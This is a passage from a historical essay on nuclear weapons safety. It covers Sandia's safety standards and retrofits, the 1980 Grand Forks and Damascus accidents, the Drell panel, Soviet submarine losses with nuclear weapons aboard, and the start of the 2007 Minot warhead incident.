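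Cutting the number of flights reduces every kind of flying accident, including kinds nobody has thought of. Going from twelve bombers a day to four lowered the expected number of accidents by two-thirds, provided that each flight stayed as dangerous as before. Engineering changes would have had to make each flight three times as safe to achieve the same result. The Thule crash still happened under the smaller program. Taking the weapons off the aircraft meant that the next crash on such a flight could not scatter plutonium or set off a nuclear explosion, whatever caused it.

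Unlike an engineering fix, ending the flights meant giving up whatever they provided. In 1968 that loss was small, since missiles had taken over much of the bombers' role. Sagan, in *On the Brink*, applies similar reasoning to the present American arsenal. He argues that accidents will happen, and that no current policy goal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch.

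The Air Force still kept some of its bombers on ground alert and its missiles ready in their silos. These weapons no longer faced the hazards of flight, but fires and maintenance mistakes could damage them.

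## Grand Forks and Damascus, 1980: weapons already known to need repair

After airborne alert ended, many of the same weapons remained on parked bombers and in missile silos. In September 1980, a fire in North Dakota and an explosion in Arkansas endangered three types of these weapons within four days. Sandia's engineers had been warning for several years about two of those types and about a weapon closely related to the third. They based their warnings on a numerical safety standard that the older weapons had never had to meet.

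### One in a million of what?

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the new standard on 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after the crash at Thule. His talks with Sandia's engineers dated from 1967, according to Stevens, so the crash did not prompt the standard. Walske wanted to clear up an ambiguity. A typical requirement of the time allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature nuclear detonation during storage, transport and handling, but did not specify whether this applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. If it applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have about a one-in-100 chance of an accidental detonation, which no official could have defended in public. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident.

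Walske therefore set one limit for everyday conditions and another for accidents. The original wording appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell. Stevens adds the limit for warheads in flight.

| Situation | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operations, before launch or the first arming signal | One nuclear detonation in a billion, per weapon lifetime |
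| Abnormal environments, before launch or the first arming signal | One nuclear detonation in a million, per weapon exposure or accident |
| Warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | One nuclear detonation in 10,000 |
| High explosive set off at any one point | One chance in a million of a yield above four pounds of TNT |

The one-point rule followed in April. It also required designers to build one-point safety into the nuclear design itself, which ruled out the mechanical safing devices that some earlier weapons depended on.

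The National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The original documents contain no annual figure, but the everyday limit implies a similar one. At one in a billion each, 10,000 weapons have a combined risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in a million a year if they last ten years. The stockpile averaged about 27,000 weapons in the 1960s, so its combined risk would have been nearly three times as high. The accident limit has no fixed annual equivalent, because the yearly risk depends on how many weapons are in accidents.

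Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the limits to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. He had written the limits for future designs, and they did not require anyone to modify weapons already in service.

### Strong links, weak links and insensitive explosives

Sandia's staff were already arguing about safety before Walske's letter. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California laboratory, pointed out in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more people at Sandia assessed reliability than safety. Managers recalled the paper and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought the paper overlooked Sandia's achievements and could have damaged its influence in Washington, but he credits Brumleve with starting a serious debate.

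In July 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. His half-dozen engineers had about two years to find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude. If they failed, they would go back to ordinary development work. One early project, Crescent, tried to design a bomb strong enough for its high explosive to survive a crash. The bomb would have been several inches wider and proportionally heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept. Crescent's more useful product was an arming switch that responded to a train of pulses instead of a steady 28 volts.

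By 1972 Sandia had developed this idea into Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which combined a protective barrier with strong and weak links. One strong link closes only when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and a second closes only when the weapon's motion matches that of a real flight. A weak link inside the barrier, such as a capacitor the weapon needs to fire, fails permanently in less heat than it takes to defeat the strong links.

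Tests and analysis made the engineers confident that a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in no more than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, both would fail in no more than one accident in a million. A very hot fire could defeat both at once, so the weapon also has a weak link. It sits in the same place as the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

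Some aircraft were too old to use the full system. The first bomb to have it, the B61-5, reached the Air Force in 1977, but the F-4 fighter could not send the bomb the right signals in flight. At the Air Force's request, designers added an outside switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety components. The Air Force then wanted to leave the switch on bypass throughout ground alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had sent stray voltages to their bombs several times in the previous four years and had once operated a safety component. A joint review approved the Air Force's rules anyway. Stevens thinks nobody pressed the matter because the F-4 was about to leave the nuclear role.

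Strong links do not keep plutonium from spreading if the high explosive goes off. The laboratories' solution was insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979. The House Armed Services Committee panel compares it with the conventional kind:

| Property | Conventional | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that will detonate it | About 0.001 ounce | More than 4 ounces |
| Smallest diameter through which a detonation spreads | About 0.1 inch | 0.5 inch |
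| Shock pressure that will detonate it | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed that will detonate it | About 100 miles an hour | About 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour |

A falling bomb or a crashing aircraft can easily exceed 100 miles an hour, but few accidents come near 1,200. However, insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a weapon needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier for the same yield.

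### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the weapons in service in light of what Sandia now knew about fires and crashes, and concluded that the ones carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed fitting the new safety system to the older bombs regularly kept on alert. These included the B28, formerly called the Mark 28, the type of bomb that had broken up at Palomares and Thule.

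Sandia's senior managers rejected the idea in February 1974. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually, and did not want to spend money on repairs that could go to research. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's nuclear weapons programs in Washington. Graves and his staff did not support it.

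Fowler put the warning in a letter to Graves on 15 November 1974. He proposed a ten-year program to retire or retrofit seven types of air-delivered weapon and to replace four others with new ones. In the meantime, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk, and he wanted these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Some people at the Pentagon called his warning the Halloween letter because of the shock it had supposedly given Donald Cotter, who by then held Walske's old post.

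Graves and Cotter went to Sandia to see the evidence. An engineer named Stan Spray had laid out weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and real accidents. The presentation became known as the Burned-Board Briefing, after a charred circuit board. It contradicted the old assumption that a fire would simply disable a weapon. According to Stevens, both men reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". The National Security Archive says officials saw the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. Spray and his colleagues kept giving it, and about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990.

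### Reviews, and agreement in principle

The main official response was a joint study of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. Stevens praises its technical work, which used a method that Spray and a colleague designed. The National Security Archive, citing a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, reports the study's central finding that nobody could predict when some accidents would cause a nuclear detonation. The analysts could not even show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

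That finding could support opposite policies. Someone who thinks a weapon must be proved safe would take it off alert or repair it. Senior officials instead reasoned that because no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons. Sandia's experts thought this was too relaxed. In the autumn of 1977 Brodie, who had served under Cotter at the Pentagon before joining Sandia, began drawing up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements that the weapons factories could carry out.

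Sandia's studies marked four weapons as "time urgent" because of the risk of a nuclear detonation. They were the B28 bomb, the much larger B53 bomb, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

The Defense Department agreed with the plan's aims in March 1979, but it accepted only two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. It preferred to replace old weapons, and would allow retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing new ones. The government eventually carried out three retrofits. Early retirements and changes in deployment helped it meet the plan's goals for six weapons.

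Even this modest program lacked money. In 1977, Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, said that designers wanted a "vanishingly small risk" of a nuclear detonation in any credible accident, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories. In April 1980, he told the House Armed Services Committee that "the requested funding was not included in the budget" and that he hoped it would be in the 1982 budget.

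### The fire at Grand Forks

On 15 September 1980, a B-52 was on ground alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. Its crew were starting the engines in a drill when one on the right wing caught fire. Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents lists four B28 bombs and eight short-range attack missiles (SRAMs) with W69 warheads aboard. A strong wind kept the flames away from the fuselage and the weapons. Fuel fed the fire for about three hours, until a firefighter climbed into the cockpit and shut off the supply.

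The fire never reached the weapons, so it did not test their safety features. The outcome depended on the wind direction and on one man's willingness to board a burning bomber carrying a dozen nuclear weapons. Even if each weapon had met the 1968 limit of one in a million, the combined allowed risk would have been about one in 83,000. Neither the B28 nor the W69 had the new safety system, and Sandia had concluded that the behavior of such weapons in a fire was unpredictable.

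Plutonium dispersal was the more likely danger. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had changed, plutonium could have contaminated about 60 square miles of North Dakota and Minnesota. The Drell panel's general estimates make this plausible. The panel estimated that if the high explosive in one typical weapon detonated, it could contaminate about 40 square miles downwind, and that cleanup could cost more than half a billion dollars. A fire without a detonation would contaminate about one percent as much land, because burning plutonium forms fewer particles fine enough to inhale.

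The official list of 32 accidents omits the fire because no weapon burned or broke. Stevens refers only to a "significant incident" involving two of the air-delivered weapon systems. Peurifoy and two colleagues had briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, in June 1980, apparently the first time Leaf's office had taken any part in nuclear weapon safety. The fire prompted the Air Force, after Peurifoy briefed Leaf again in January 1981, to improve firefighting at its bomber bases and change how alert crews started their engines. These measures made a fire less likely or easier to put out, but did not change the weapons.

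### The explosion at Damascus

On the evening of 18 September, three days after the Grand Forks fire, two airmen were doing routine maintenance on a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. One of them dropped a socket weighing about eight pounds. It fell about 80 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's first-stage fuel tank.

The Titan II used a liquid fuel and a liquid oxidizer that ignite when they touch. The leak filled the silo with fuel vapor and lowered the pressure that helped hold the tank rigid under the weight of the missile above it. If the tank collapsed, it could rupture the oxidizer tank and mix the two liquids. The launch crew left the complex while specialists came from Little Rock Air Force Base. In the early hours of 19 September, two of the specialists went in to measure the vapor. It exploded soon afterwards, about eight and a half hours after the puncture.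 The explosion fatally injured one of the two men, David Livingston, and hurt 21 other people.

The missile carried a nine-megaton W53, one of the most powerful warheads in the American arsenal. The explosion blew off the silo's door and threw the warhead out. Searchers found it intact, and there was no contamination.

The Fowler letter dealt only with weapons carried by aircraft, so it had not covered the W53. But the warhead shared its nuclear design with the B53 bomb, one of the four "time urgent" weapons. A bomb and a missile warhead have different arming systems, so a fault in one need not exist in the other. However, both weapons dated from the early 1960s, before designers had strong links, weak links or insensitive high explosive.

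The Damascus accident tested the warhead much more severely than Grand Forks had. The W53 went through a large explosion and a fall, but its high explosive did not go off and no firing signal reached its detonators. Its builders deserve some credit, but luck also played a part, because conventional high explosive can detonate at modest impact speeds and nobody had designed the warhead to survive being thrown out of a silo. The official summary does not describe the state of the arming system afterwards.

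The repairs that Sandia had proposed would have made the outcome of an accident depend less on where the weapon landed or which way the wind blew, though they would not have stopped an airman from dropping a socket or an engine from catching fire. Stevens had recommended that summer that Sandia send a senior weapon designer to accidents instead of a staff specialist, so Peurifoy represented Sandia at Damascus and saw the result himself.

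### The case for waiting

The officials who put off repairs had some reasonable arguments. The laboratories and factories had limited capacity, so repairing an old bomb took up room that could have gone to building a new one. A new weapon would include the safety system from the start, while a retrofit might go into a bomb due to retire in a few years. In 1979 the Defense Department could fairly have called replacement the better long-term solution.

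Cost was also a concern. The government had planned to put the new safety features in a large bomb, the B77, but canceled the bomb in December 1977 because it was too expensive. The Livermore laboratory blamed Sandia's safety system for pricing new weapons "out of the market". According to Stevens, later reviews instead blamed the large number of new technologies in the bomb. The Drell panel called the safety system "relatively simple and inexpensive". Insensitive explosive had a greater drawback, since it took up weight and space that could have gone to yield or range.

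Reliability mattered too, because each strong link is one more part that has to work in an ordered attack, and a weak link is designed to fail. Removing a weapon from alert bombers also had military disadvantages, and these were greater in 1974 than in 1990, when the Cold War was ending.

Harold Smith, a scientist who advised the Air Force, reviewed Sandia's conclusions about the burned boards at Leaf's request and disagreed with them. He thought a burning weapon would behave very predictably, because short circuits to ground would be so common that no power could reach the dangerous parts. The main problem, in his view, would be a bomb that no longer worked. Stevens calls this "incredibly naïve". Smith was probably right about most fires, since damaged electronics usually stop working. But a one-in-a-million limit has to cover the rare fire in which damage connects the wrong two wires, and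 Sandia's tests had shown that such connections could form.

The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group outside the government, raised a more radical objection. Its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* estimated that a person was roughly a million times less likely to die from a nuclear weapons accident than from other accidents, and concluded that the drive for greater safety mainly protected the laboratories' jobs and funding. This is a useful check on Sandia's claims, because Sandia stood to receive much of the work it recommended. However, the estimate relies on the small number of past deaths, and a single nuclear detonation near a city would overturn it. The officials' argument that nothing had exploded so far has the same weakness.

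None of these reasons fully explains the delay. Fowler had also asked in his letter that, as a temporary measure, the doubtful weapons be kept off alert unless a mission truly required them. That did not need a new factory line or a new design. Officials could have judged the missions one by one in 1975, but Stevens describes their response to the letter as mostly delay.

### The SRAM and its W69 warhead

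The government began to modify weapons in 1984, eleven years after engineers had identified how to do it. A presidential task force found this "distressing" in 1985. By then Sandia was most concerned about the SRAM, which remained on alert bombers like the one at Grand Forks. The House Armed Services Committee panel later described how an accident during engine-start drills, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber parked near the runway, could expose the missile to fire.

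Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Stevens, who sided with Peurifoy and concedes that others might interpret the events differently. In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of nuclear weapons programs at the Energy Department, to invite senior officials to a briefing on the older weapons. He got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter in person with Wade's superior, who agreed it was serious and referred him back to Wade. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, his counterpart at the Pentagon. Stevens calls their correspondence "evasive actions".

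In July 1988 a review group led by Gordon Moe, a defense contractor, reported to the Energy Department that "attention to safety has waned" and that the risk would stay unacceptably high until someone dealt with the known problems. Welber tried once more before he left Sandia in 1989. His staff had drafted a letter to an official more senior than Wade, but to keep good relations with the office that Sandia reported to, Welber softened it and sent it to Wade, who did not answer.

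The breakthrough came in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited Sandia for briefings. He asked Peurifoy whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the weapons. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and offered to raise the subject himself. Moe then briefed Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy come. Peurifoy almost missed the meeting because Sandia's executive vice president refused to approve the travel. Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him go.

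A new safety committee ordered a study of the missile that autumn. Barker, who wrote the study's terms, required numerical estimates of the risk. It was fair to ask how far the missile fell short of the 1968 limits, since those limits were numerical. Stevens presents the requirement as an obstacle, because the Energy Department had long held that the behavior of old weapons in an accident was too unpredictable to quantify. The study appeared in July 1990 and supported those who had already judged the missile inadequate.

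By that time the dispute was public. The directors of the three weapons laboratories had told Congress that spring of their concerns about the W69. On 25 May the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the SRAM on alert. In June, Cheney ordered crews to take the missile off alert bombers temporarily, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed Drell and two other physicists, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. Stevens credits the outcome to persistence, a lucky visit by a senator and a leak to the press, and dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors settled the matter.

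### The Drell panel and the ban

The panel reported in December 1990. It commended the military for having had no accident since 1968 that scattered plutonium or produced a nuclear yield. But it found that only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern detonation safety system, which Sandia had developed 18 years earlier, and only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive.

New calculations added to the panel's concerns. Earlier computer models had simulated an accidental explosion in two dimensions. Faster computers now made three-dimensional models possible, and these showed that the older results were inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than designers had believed. The government had responded quickly to one such problem in its nuclear artillery shells, which suggests that long delays were avoidable.

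The panel wanted the government to fit the modern safety system to every weapon. It also wanted every bomb and missile loaded on aircraft to have insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, a core designed to hold molten plutonium through a fuel fire lasting several hours. Independent "red teams" would look for dangers that the designers had missed. The panel argued that in any dispute, the burden of proof should fall on those who said a weapon was safe. This reversed the reasoning that officials had applied to the stockpile study in the 1970s.

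A new weapon, the W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, also raised safety concerns. In 1983 the Navy had chosen conventional high explosive for it. The warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, so an accident while loading the missile might set off both the propellant and the warheads' explosive. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept smaller yields, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Planners had judged the safety benefit too small to justify these losses, since crews handled the missiles at isolated bases. The panel asked for an urgent review while production was interrupted, but did not say the planners were wrong.

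The same month, 16 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney made permanent the ban on loading the SRAM on alert bombers in peacetime. The missiles stayed in the war reserve. The panel objected that crews might have to load them again in a crisis, when they would be under great stress.

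## Soviet submarines lost with nuclear weapons aboard

Six years after the Titan II explosion at Damascus, a liquid-fueled missile exploded inside the Soviet submarine K-219, which then sank in the Atlantic with about 30 nuclear warheads. As far as outsiders know, it was the third of four Soviet submarines to sink with nuclear weapons aboard. The Soviet government never published a list of its accidents, so the evidence for each loss comes from a different mix of sources.

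| Submarine | Lost | Cause | Nuclear weapons aboard | Recovered | Best evidence for the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-129 | March 1968, North Pacific | Unknown | Two torpedoes, three missiles | Bow section with two warheads | Russian government report, 1993 |
| K-8 | April 1970, Bay of Biscay | Fire | Number unpublished | Nothing | Russian government report, 1993 |
| K-219 | October 1986, off Bermuda | Missile explosion | About 30 warheads | Nothing | Politburo minutes, 1986 |
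| K-278 *Komsomolets* | April 1989, Norwegian Sea | Fire | Two torpedoes | Nothing | Russian work to seal the wreck |

### The explosion aboard K-219

K-219 had two reactors and 16 tubes for R-27 ballistic missiles. The navy had welded one tube shut after an earlier leak. On 3 October 1986, while the submarine was on patrol about 700 miles from Bermuda, the seal on another tube failed.

The R-27 burned a liquid fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidizer that forms nitric acid in water. According to The National Interest's *‘Sir, We Just Dumped Our Nuclear Weapons’*, seawater entered the missile tube and mixed with the oxidizer, and the acid ate through part of the missile. A crewman vented the tube, but the missile exploded. *In 1986 a Russian Submarine with 27 Nuclear Missiles Sank And Exploded* (Peck, 2019) reports that the blast threw the missile and its warheads into the sea.

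The National Security Archive (2016) instead blames missile fuel that leaked into the tube. Both accounts could be right if the acid opened the fuel tank, but neither cites an official investigation. The tube number is also uncertain, since The National Interest gives 16 and Peck gives 6.

The explosion and fire damaged the reactor controls. The Archive says the crew had to shut down both reactors by hand, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mentions only one. Sergey Preminin, a seaman, stayed in the reactor compartment to do this and never got out. The Archive counts four deaths, including his, while Peck counts five.

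A Soviet merchant ship began towing the submarine, but the line broke, and K-219 sank on 6 October in about 5,500 metres of water. Its captain, Igor Britanov, stayed aboard until the final moments. Prosecutors investigated him but dropped all charges in 1987. The Soviet side claimed that an American submarine, the USS *Augusta*, had hit K-219. The US Navy denied this, and according to Peck, Britanov did too.

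The figure of about 30 warheads comes from the Archive, which does not separate missile warheads from torpedo warheads. Peck's headline gives 27 nuclear missiles, but the boat had only 16 tubes, so the number probably comes from the missile's name, R-27. The IAEA's entry for K-219 lists the reactors but no weapons.

The best evidence of weapons aboard is the record of a Politburo meeting on the day of the sinking. Soviet leaders asked whether the pressure at great depth could cause a nuclear explosion. The head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, replied that experts had ruled this out, and that any contamination would spread slowly and never reach the surface. An American admiral also said the wreck posed no danger. The IAEA lists no monitoring at the site that could test these predictions. Peck reports that the wreck lies in two pieces, with several missile hatches open and the missiles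 gone.

Like the missile on K-219, the Titan II at Damascus used nitrogen tetroxide, and in both accidents a small mechanical failure led to an explosion. But the crew at Damascus could leave, and their missile stood alone in its silo. The damaged missile on K-219 shared a hull with other missiles, two reactors and more than 100 men, and the seawater that started the reaction was just outside the hatch. American submarines avoided this hazard by carrying solid-fuel missiles. Investigators could inspect the Damascus warhead afterwards, but nobody has recovered the warheads from K-219, so nobody can tell how their arming systems behaved.

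SlashGear's *This Soviet Submarine Narrowly Avoided Nuclear Disaster* attributes the accident to longer patrols, which left less time for maintenance and training. This is plausible, but a popular article is weak evidence. The article also quotes Ilya Kolton, a veteran Soviet submarine commander, who in 1989 blamed construction defects, poor rescue equipment and a navy that was slow to adopt new ideas. Kolton knew the service firsthand, but he was describing recent submarine accidents in general.

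### K-129 and K-8

The IAEA's *Database on radioactive material resulting from historical dumping, accidents and losses at sea* is the main source for the two earlier sinkings. K-129, a diesel submarine carrying two nuclear torpedoes and three ballistic missiles, disappeared in the North Pacific on 6 March 1968. The database gives no cause for the loss.

In August 1974 the *Glomar Explorer*, a CIA ship, raised the submarine's bow from about 6,000 metres. The database lists two nuclear warheads as recovered without leakage. It does not account for the warheads on the three missiles, which may still be on the seabed.

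The database lists the radioactivity of the two recovered warheads as 37 gigabecquerels, exactly one curie. About 16 grams of plutonium would have that activity, while the American bombs at Thule held about two kilograms each. Either the figure is nominal or the cores were mostly uranium, which is far less radioactive.

On 8 April 1970, a fire started aboard the nuclear-powered submarine K-8 in the Bay of Biscay when oil came into contact with the equipment that renewed the air. The crew shut down both reactors, but the fire destroyed rubber seals in the hull and water came in. The submarine sank in a storm three days later, in about 4,000 metres of water. The database lists nuclear warheads aboard as confirmed but does not give their number, and it lists no monitoring of the wreck.

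For both submarines, the IAEA cites a Russian government commission's 1993 report on radioactive waste at sea, along with Russian naval histories. An admission by the successor government is better evidence than a memoir or a foreign intelligence estimate, so it is fairly well established that these two boats carried nuclear weapons. For K-219, the IAEA cites only naval histories.

### Komsomolets

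K-278 *Komsomolets* is the only one of the four wrecks that scientists have studied closely. A fire broke out in its stern on 7 April 1989, and it sank southwest of Bear Island in 1,680 metres of water. Of the 69 men aboard, 42 died. *Status of the sunken nuclear submarine Komsomolets* (2024), published by Norway's radiation safety authority (DSA), says the submarine had one reactor and reportedly two nuclear torpedoes.

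Montgomery (1995), in *The Komsomolets Disaster*, an article in a CIA journal, wrongly gives the submarine two reactors. An intelligence publication made this basic error six years after a well-publicized sinking, which is a reason for caution about intelligence estimates of the weapons on other submarines. The evidence for the Komsomolets's two nuclear torpedoes is stronger. According to Gizmodo, the torpedo tubes were sealed with titanium plugs and other exposed areas with titanium plates in 1994, because there was evidence that the warheads were open to the sea. Russia would hardly have paid for that work if the torpedoes had been conventional.

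Norway has monitored the area every year since 1990, but at that depth researchers could not be sure how close to the wreck they were sampling. In 2019 they used a remotely operated vehicle to take samples right beside it. Near a ventilation pipe, caesium-137 reached 800,000 times its normal level in the Norwegian Sea, and strontium-90 reached 400,000 times. The releases were intermittent, and the surrounding water quickly diluted them. The ratios of plutonium isotopes in the releases pointed to damaged reactor fuel in direct contact with seawater.

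However, the researchers found no sign of plutonium from the warheads, even though the hull around the torpedo compartment is badly damaged. Weapons plutonium has its own mix of isotopes, which distinguishes it from other sources. They published the full analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, as Physics World reported. A separate Russian study found only background levels of plutonium in the sediment, according to The Barents Observer's *37 years on, no signs of leakage from plutonium warheads*.

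Two national teams with different interests agree on this finding about leakage so far, making it the best-supported finding about any Soviet weapon on the seabed. Nobody has published an inspection of the warheads, and the Russian coverings still slow the flow of water past them. FFI's *The environmental impact of the sunken submarine Komsomolets*, a Norwegian defense study based on what was known in 1995, concludes that the wreck is no significant hazard "today or in the future". The measurements support that conclusion for the present, but the future hazard depends on how fast the metal corrodes, which DSA says needs more research.

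### Accidents that nobody confirmed

The IAEA compiled its records of accidents at sea from published literature and then asked governments to confirm them. Its *Inventory of accidents and losses at sea involving radioactive material* (2001) marked ten accidents as unconfirmed, five Soviet and five American. The United States later supplied details of its early losses. In the updated database, four of the American accidents are confirmed, while the fifth and all five Soviet ones no longer appear.

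Four of those five Soviet entries mentioned nuclear weapons:

- a submarine in the Bay of Naples in January 1970, with nuclear torpedoes
- a submarine in the northeast Atlantic in April 1970, with four weapons
- a destroyer in the Black Sea in September 1974, with an unstated number
- a submarine off Kamchatka in June 1983, with eight weapons

The April 1970 entry is probably K-8, in which case the figure of four may be someone's estimate of its warheads. The 1983 entry matches K-429, which sank off Kamchatka that year. According to Arctic Portal, the navy raised it and returned it to service. K-429 had eight missile launchers, so the "eight nuclear weapons" could be a count of launchers by someone who did not know what was in them. The sinking was real, so an entry's disappearance from the IAEA's list shows only that no government confirmed it.

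On present evidence, the *Kursk*, which sank in 2000, does not belong with the other four. Russia said it had no nuclear warheads aboard, and Norwegian samples taken beside the wreck before Russia raised it in 2001 showed no added radioactivity.

Accidents on land are much harder to trace. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. That confidence is reasonable for nuclear explosions, which would be hard to hide at any size. Norwegian seismographs picked up even the explosion on the *Kursk*, at magnitude 3.5. A warhead that burned in a closed military district would have left no seismic signal, and foreigners might never have heard of it.

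### Why the losses do not give an accident rate

Calculating a Soviet accident rate like the American one would require a list of accidents and stockpile totals, and Moscow has published neither. An estimate for submarines alone would also require the number of patrols and the number of weapons carried on each, and outsiders lack reliable figures even for the submarines that sank.

The known Soviet cases are all ships lost at sea, while the American list includes only one comparable accident, the loss of the *Scorpion* in 1968. Two of the four Soviet losses happened by 1980, when the American list ends. Two sinkings against one are too few to support any conclusion about which navy was safer.

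Counting weapons instead of ships does not give a better measure of weapons safety. The Soviet total is at least 37, assuming each of K-129's missiles had one warhead and leaving out the unknown number on K-8. About 30 of those were on K-219 and would not have been lost if one seal had held. Only K-219 is known to have sunk because of a fault in its weapons. K-8 and *Komsomolets* burned for other reasons, so their losses are better evidence of how safe Soviet submarines were than of how the Soviet Union looked after its warheads.

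### Separate custody or secrecy?

The lack of known Soviet accidents on land and in the air may mean that the Soviet military had fewer accidents, or that it hid the ones it had.

The Soviet nuclear weapons industry at first stored the weapons as components and assembled them when the military needed them. In 1958 custody passed to the 12th Main Directorate of the Defense Ministry, which was separate from the units that would fire the weapons. The directorate kept warheads for bombers and early missiles in its own stores and would have released them only on orders from above. The United States had once stored only the cores of its bombs separately, but the Soviet Union stored the whole warhead away from the aircraft or missile, which protected the warhead from crashes whatever its internal design.

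The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Bombers Carried 'Dummies'* quotes a Russian general, Anatoly Solovyev, who said that Soviet bombers "never flew with nuclear weapons". Gus Dellow, a British air-power expert, did not find this credible because bombers left on the ground would be easy targets, but he was arguing from what a sensible air force would do. Solovyev had an interest in making his service look careful, and the pilots in the article could not confirm his claim because the dummies looked just like real weapons. Still, the claim is fairly well supported. Podvig, writing decades later, found no indication that Soviet bombers had ever patrolled with nuclear weapons, and during the Cuban missile crisis Soviet forces on the island stored their warheads away from the missiles.

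If Soviet bombers never flew with nuclear weapons, that would explain much of the difference between the Soviet and American accident lists, since most accidents on the American list involved aircraft. The Soviet bomber force was also smaller. In 1987 it had 165 bombers with 860 warheads, against 361 American bombers with 5,070.

However, separate storage did not remove every hazard. Solovyev said that airmen handled real weapons in ground drills, in which they raced to load them onto aircraft. Warheads also have to travel between stores and bases, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) describes one present-day base store more than 1,000 kilometres from the national store that supplies it. From the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet military installed warheads on missiles in silos and handed the complete weapons to the missile crews. By 1987 those silos held almost three times as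 many warheads as American silos did, and many of the missiles used liquid fuel.

Crews took custody of nuclear weapons when their ships deployed, so the custody explanation predicts that most known accidents would involve submarines. The secrecy explanation predicts the same, because submarines sank in international waters where other navies were watching. The four losses fit both explanations equally well.

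The silos are a better test because the weapons there were exposed and foreigners could not see them. If custody were the whole explanation, there should be some record of accidents with armed missiles after the late 1960s. The American list has only three missile accidents in 31 years, so the expected number is small. Still, it is hard to believe that a bigger force of liquid-fueled missiles had almost no serious trouble.

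There is also direct evidence of secrecy. According to the Archive, the K-219 announcement was the first time the Soviet government had informed the public immediately after such an accident. It came less than six months after Chernobyl and just before a summit with President Reagan. Raúl Castro, then Cuba's defense minister, remarked that people had previously learned of these events from the American media. In the late 1990s, an American general who toured a Russian nuclear weapons store told Air Force Magazine (1998) that he understood he was the first foreigner to enter one.

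Soviet custody practices probably explain why the country had no accident like those at Goldsboro and Palomares, because its aircraft rarely or never flew with nuclear weapons aboard. These practices cannot explain why so little has been reported about silos, storage and transport, and secrecy is the more likely reason. The safest part of the Soviet record therefore reflects a decision about where to keep the weapons, and there is too little evidence to judge how well the weapons themselves would have survived an accident.

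## Minot, 2007, and the state of American custody since

In August 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, and nobody on board or on the ground knew they were there. Each warhead had up to ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Because nothing burned or broke, the Air Force reported the flight as a "bent spear", an incident less serious than an accident, and it is not on the official list of accidents.

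### How the wrong missiles left the store

The Air Force was retiring the Advanced Cruise Missile, which B-52s carried on underwing pylons that held six each. Technicians at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the warheads with inert payloads, and bombers flew the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's inquiry, explains that planners chose to fly them because moving them by road would have taken 24 months instead of eight and cost $1.6 million more.

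The original plan for the flight on 30 August listed two pylons, G2203 and G2377. In mid-August, a maintenance supervisor replaced G2203 with G2358, whose parts were due to expire sooner. Technicians prepared G2358 and G2377, and left the warheads in G2203. But the change went only into the squadron's printed schedule, which nobody used. Supervisors relied on slides kept by a very junior airman, and the slides still listed G2203. They rushed their last planning meeting because of a scheduled power cut, and one of them copied the old pylon numbers onto a whiteboard.

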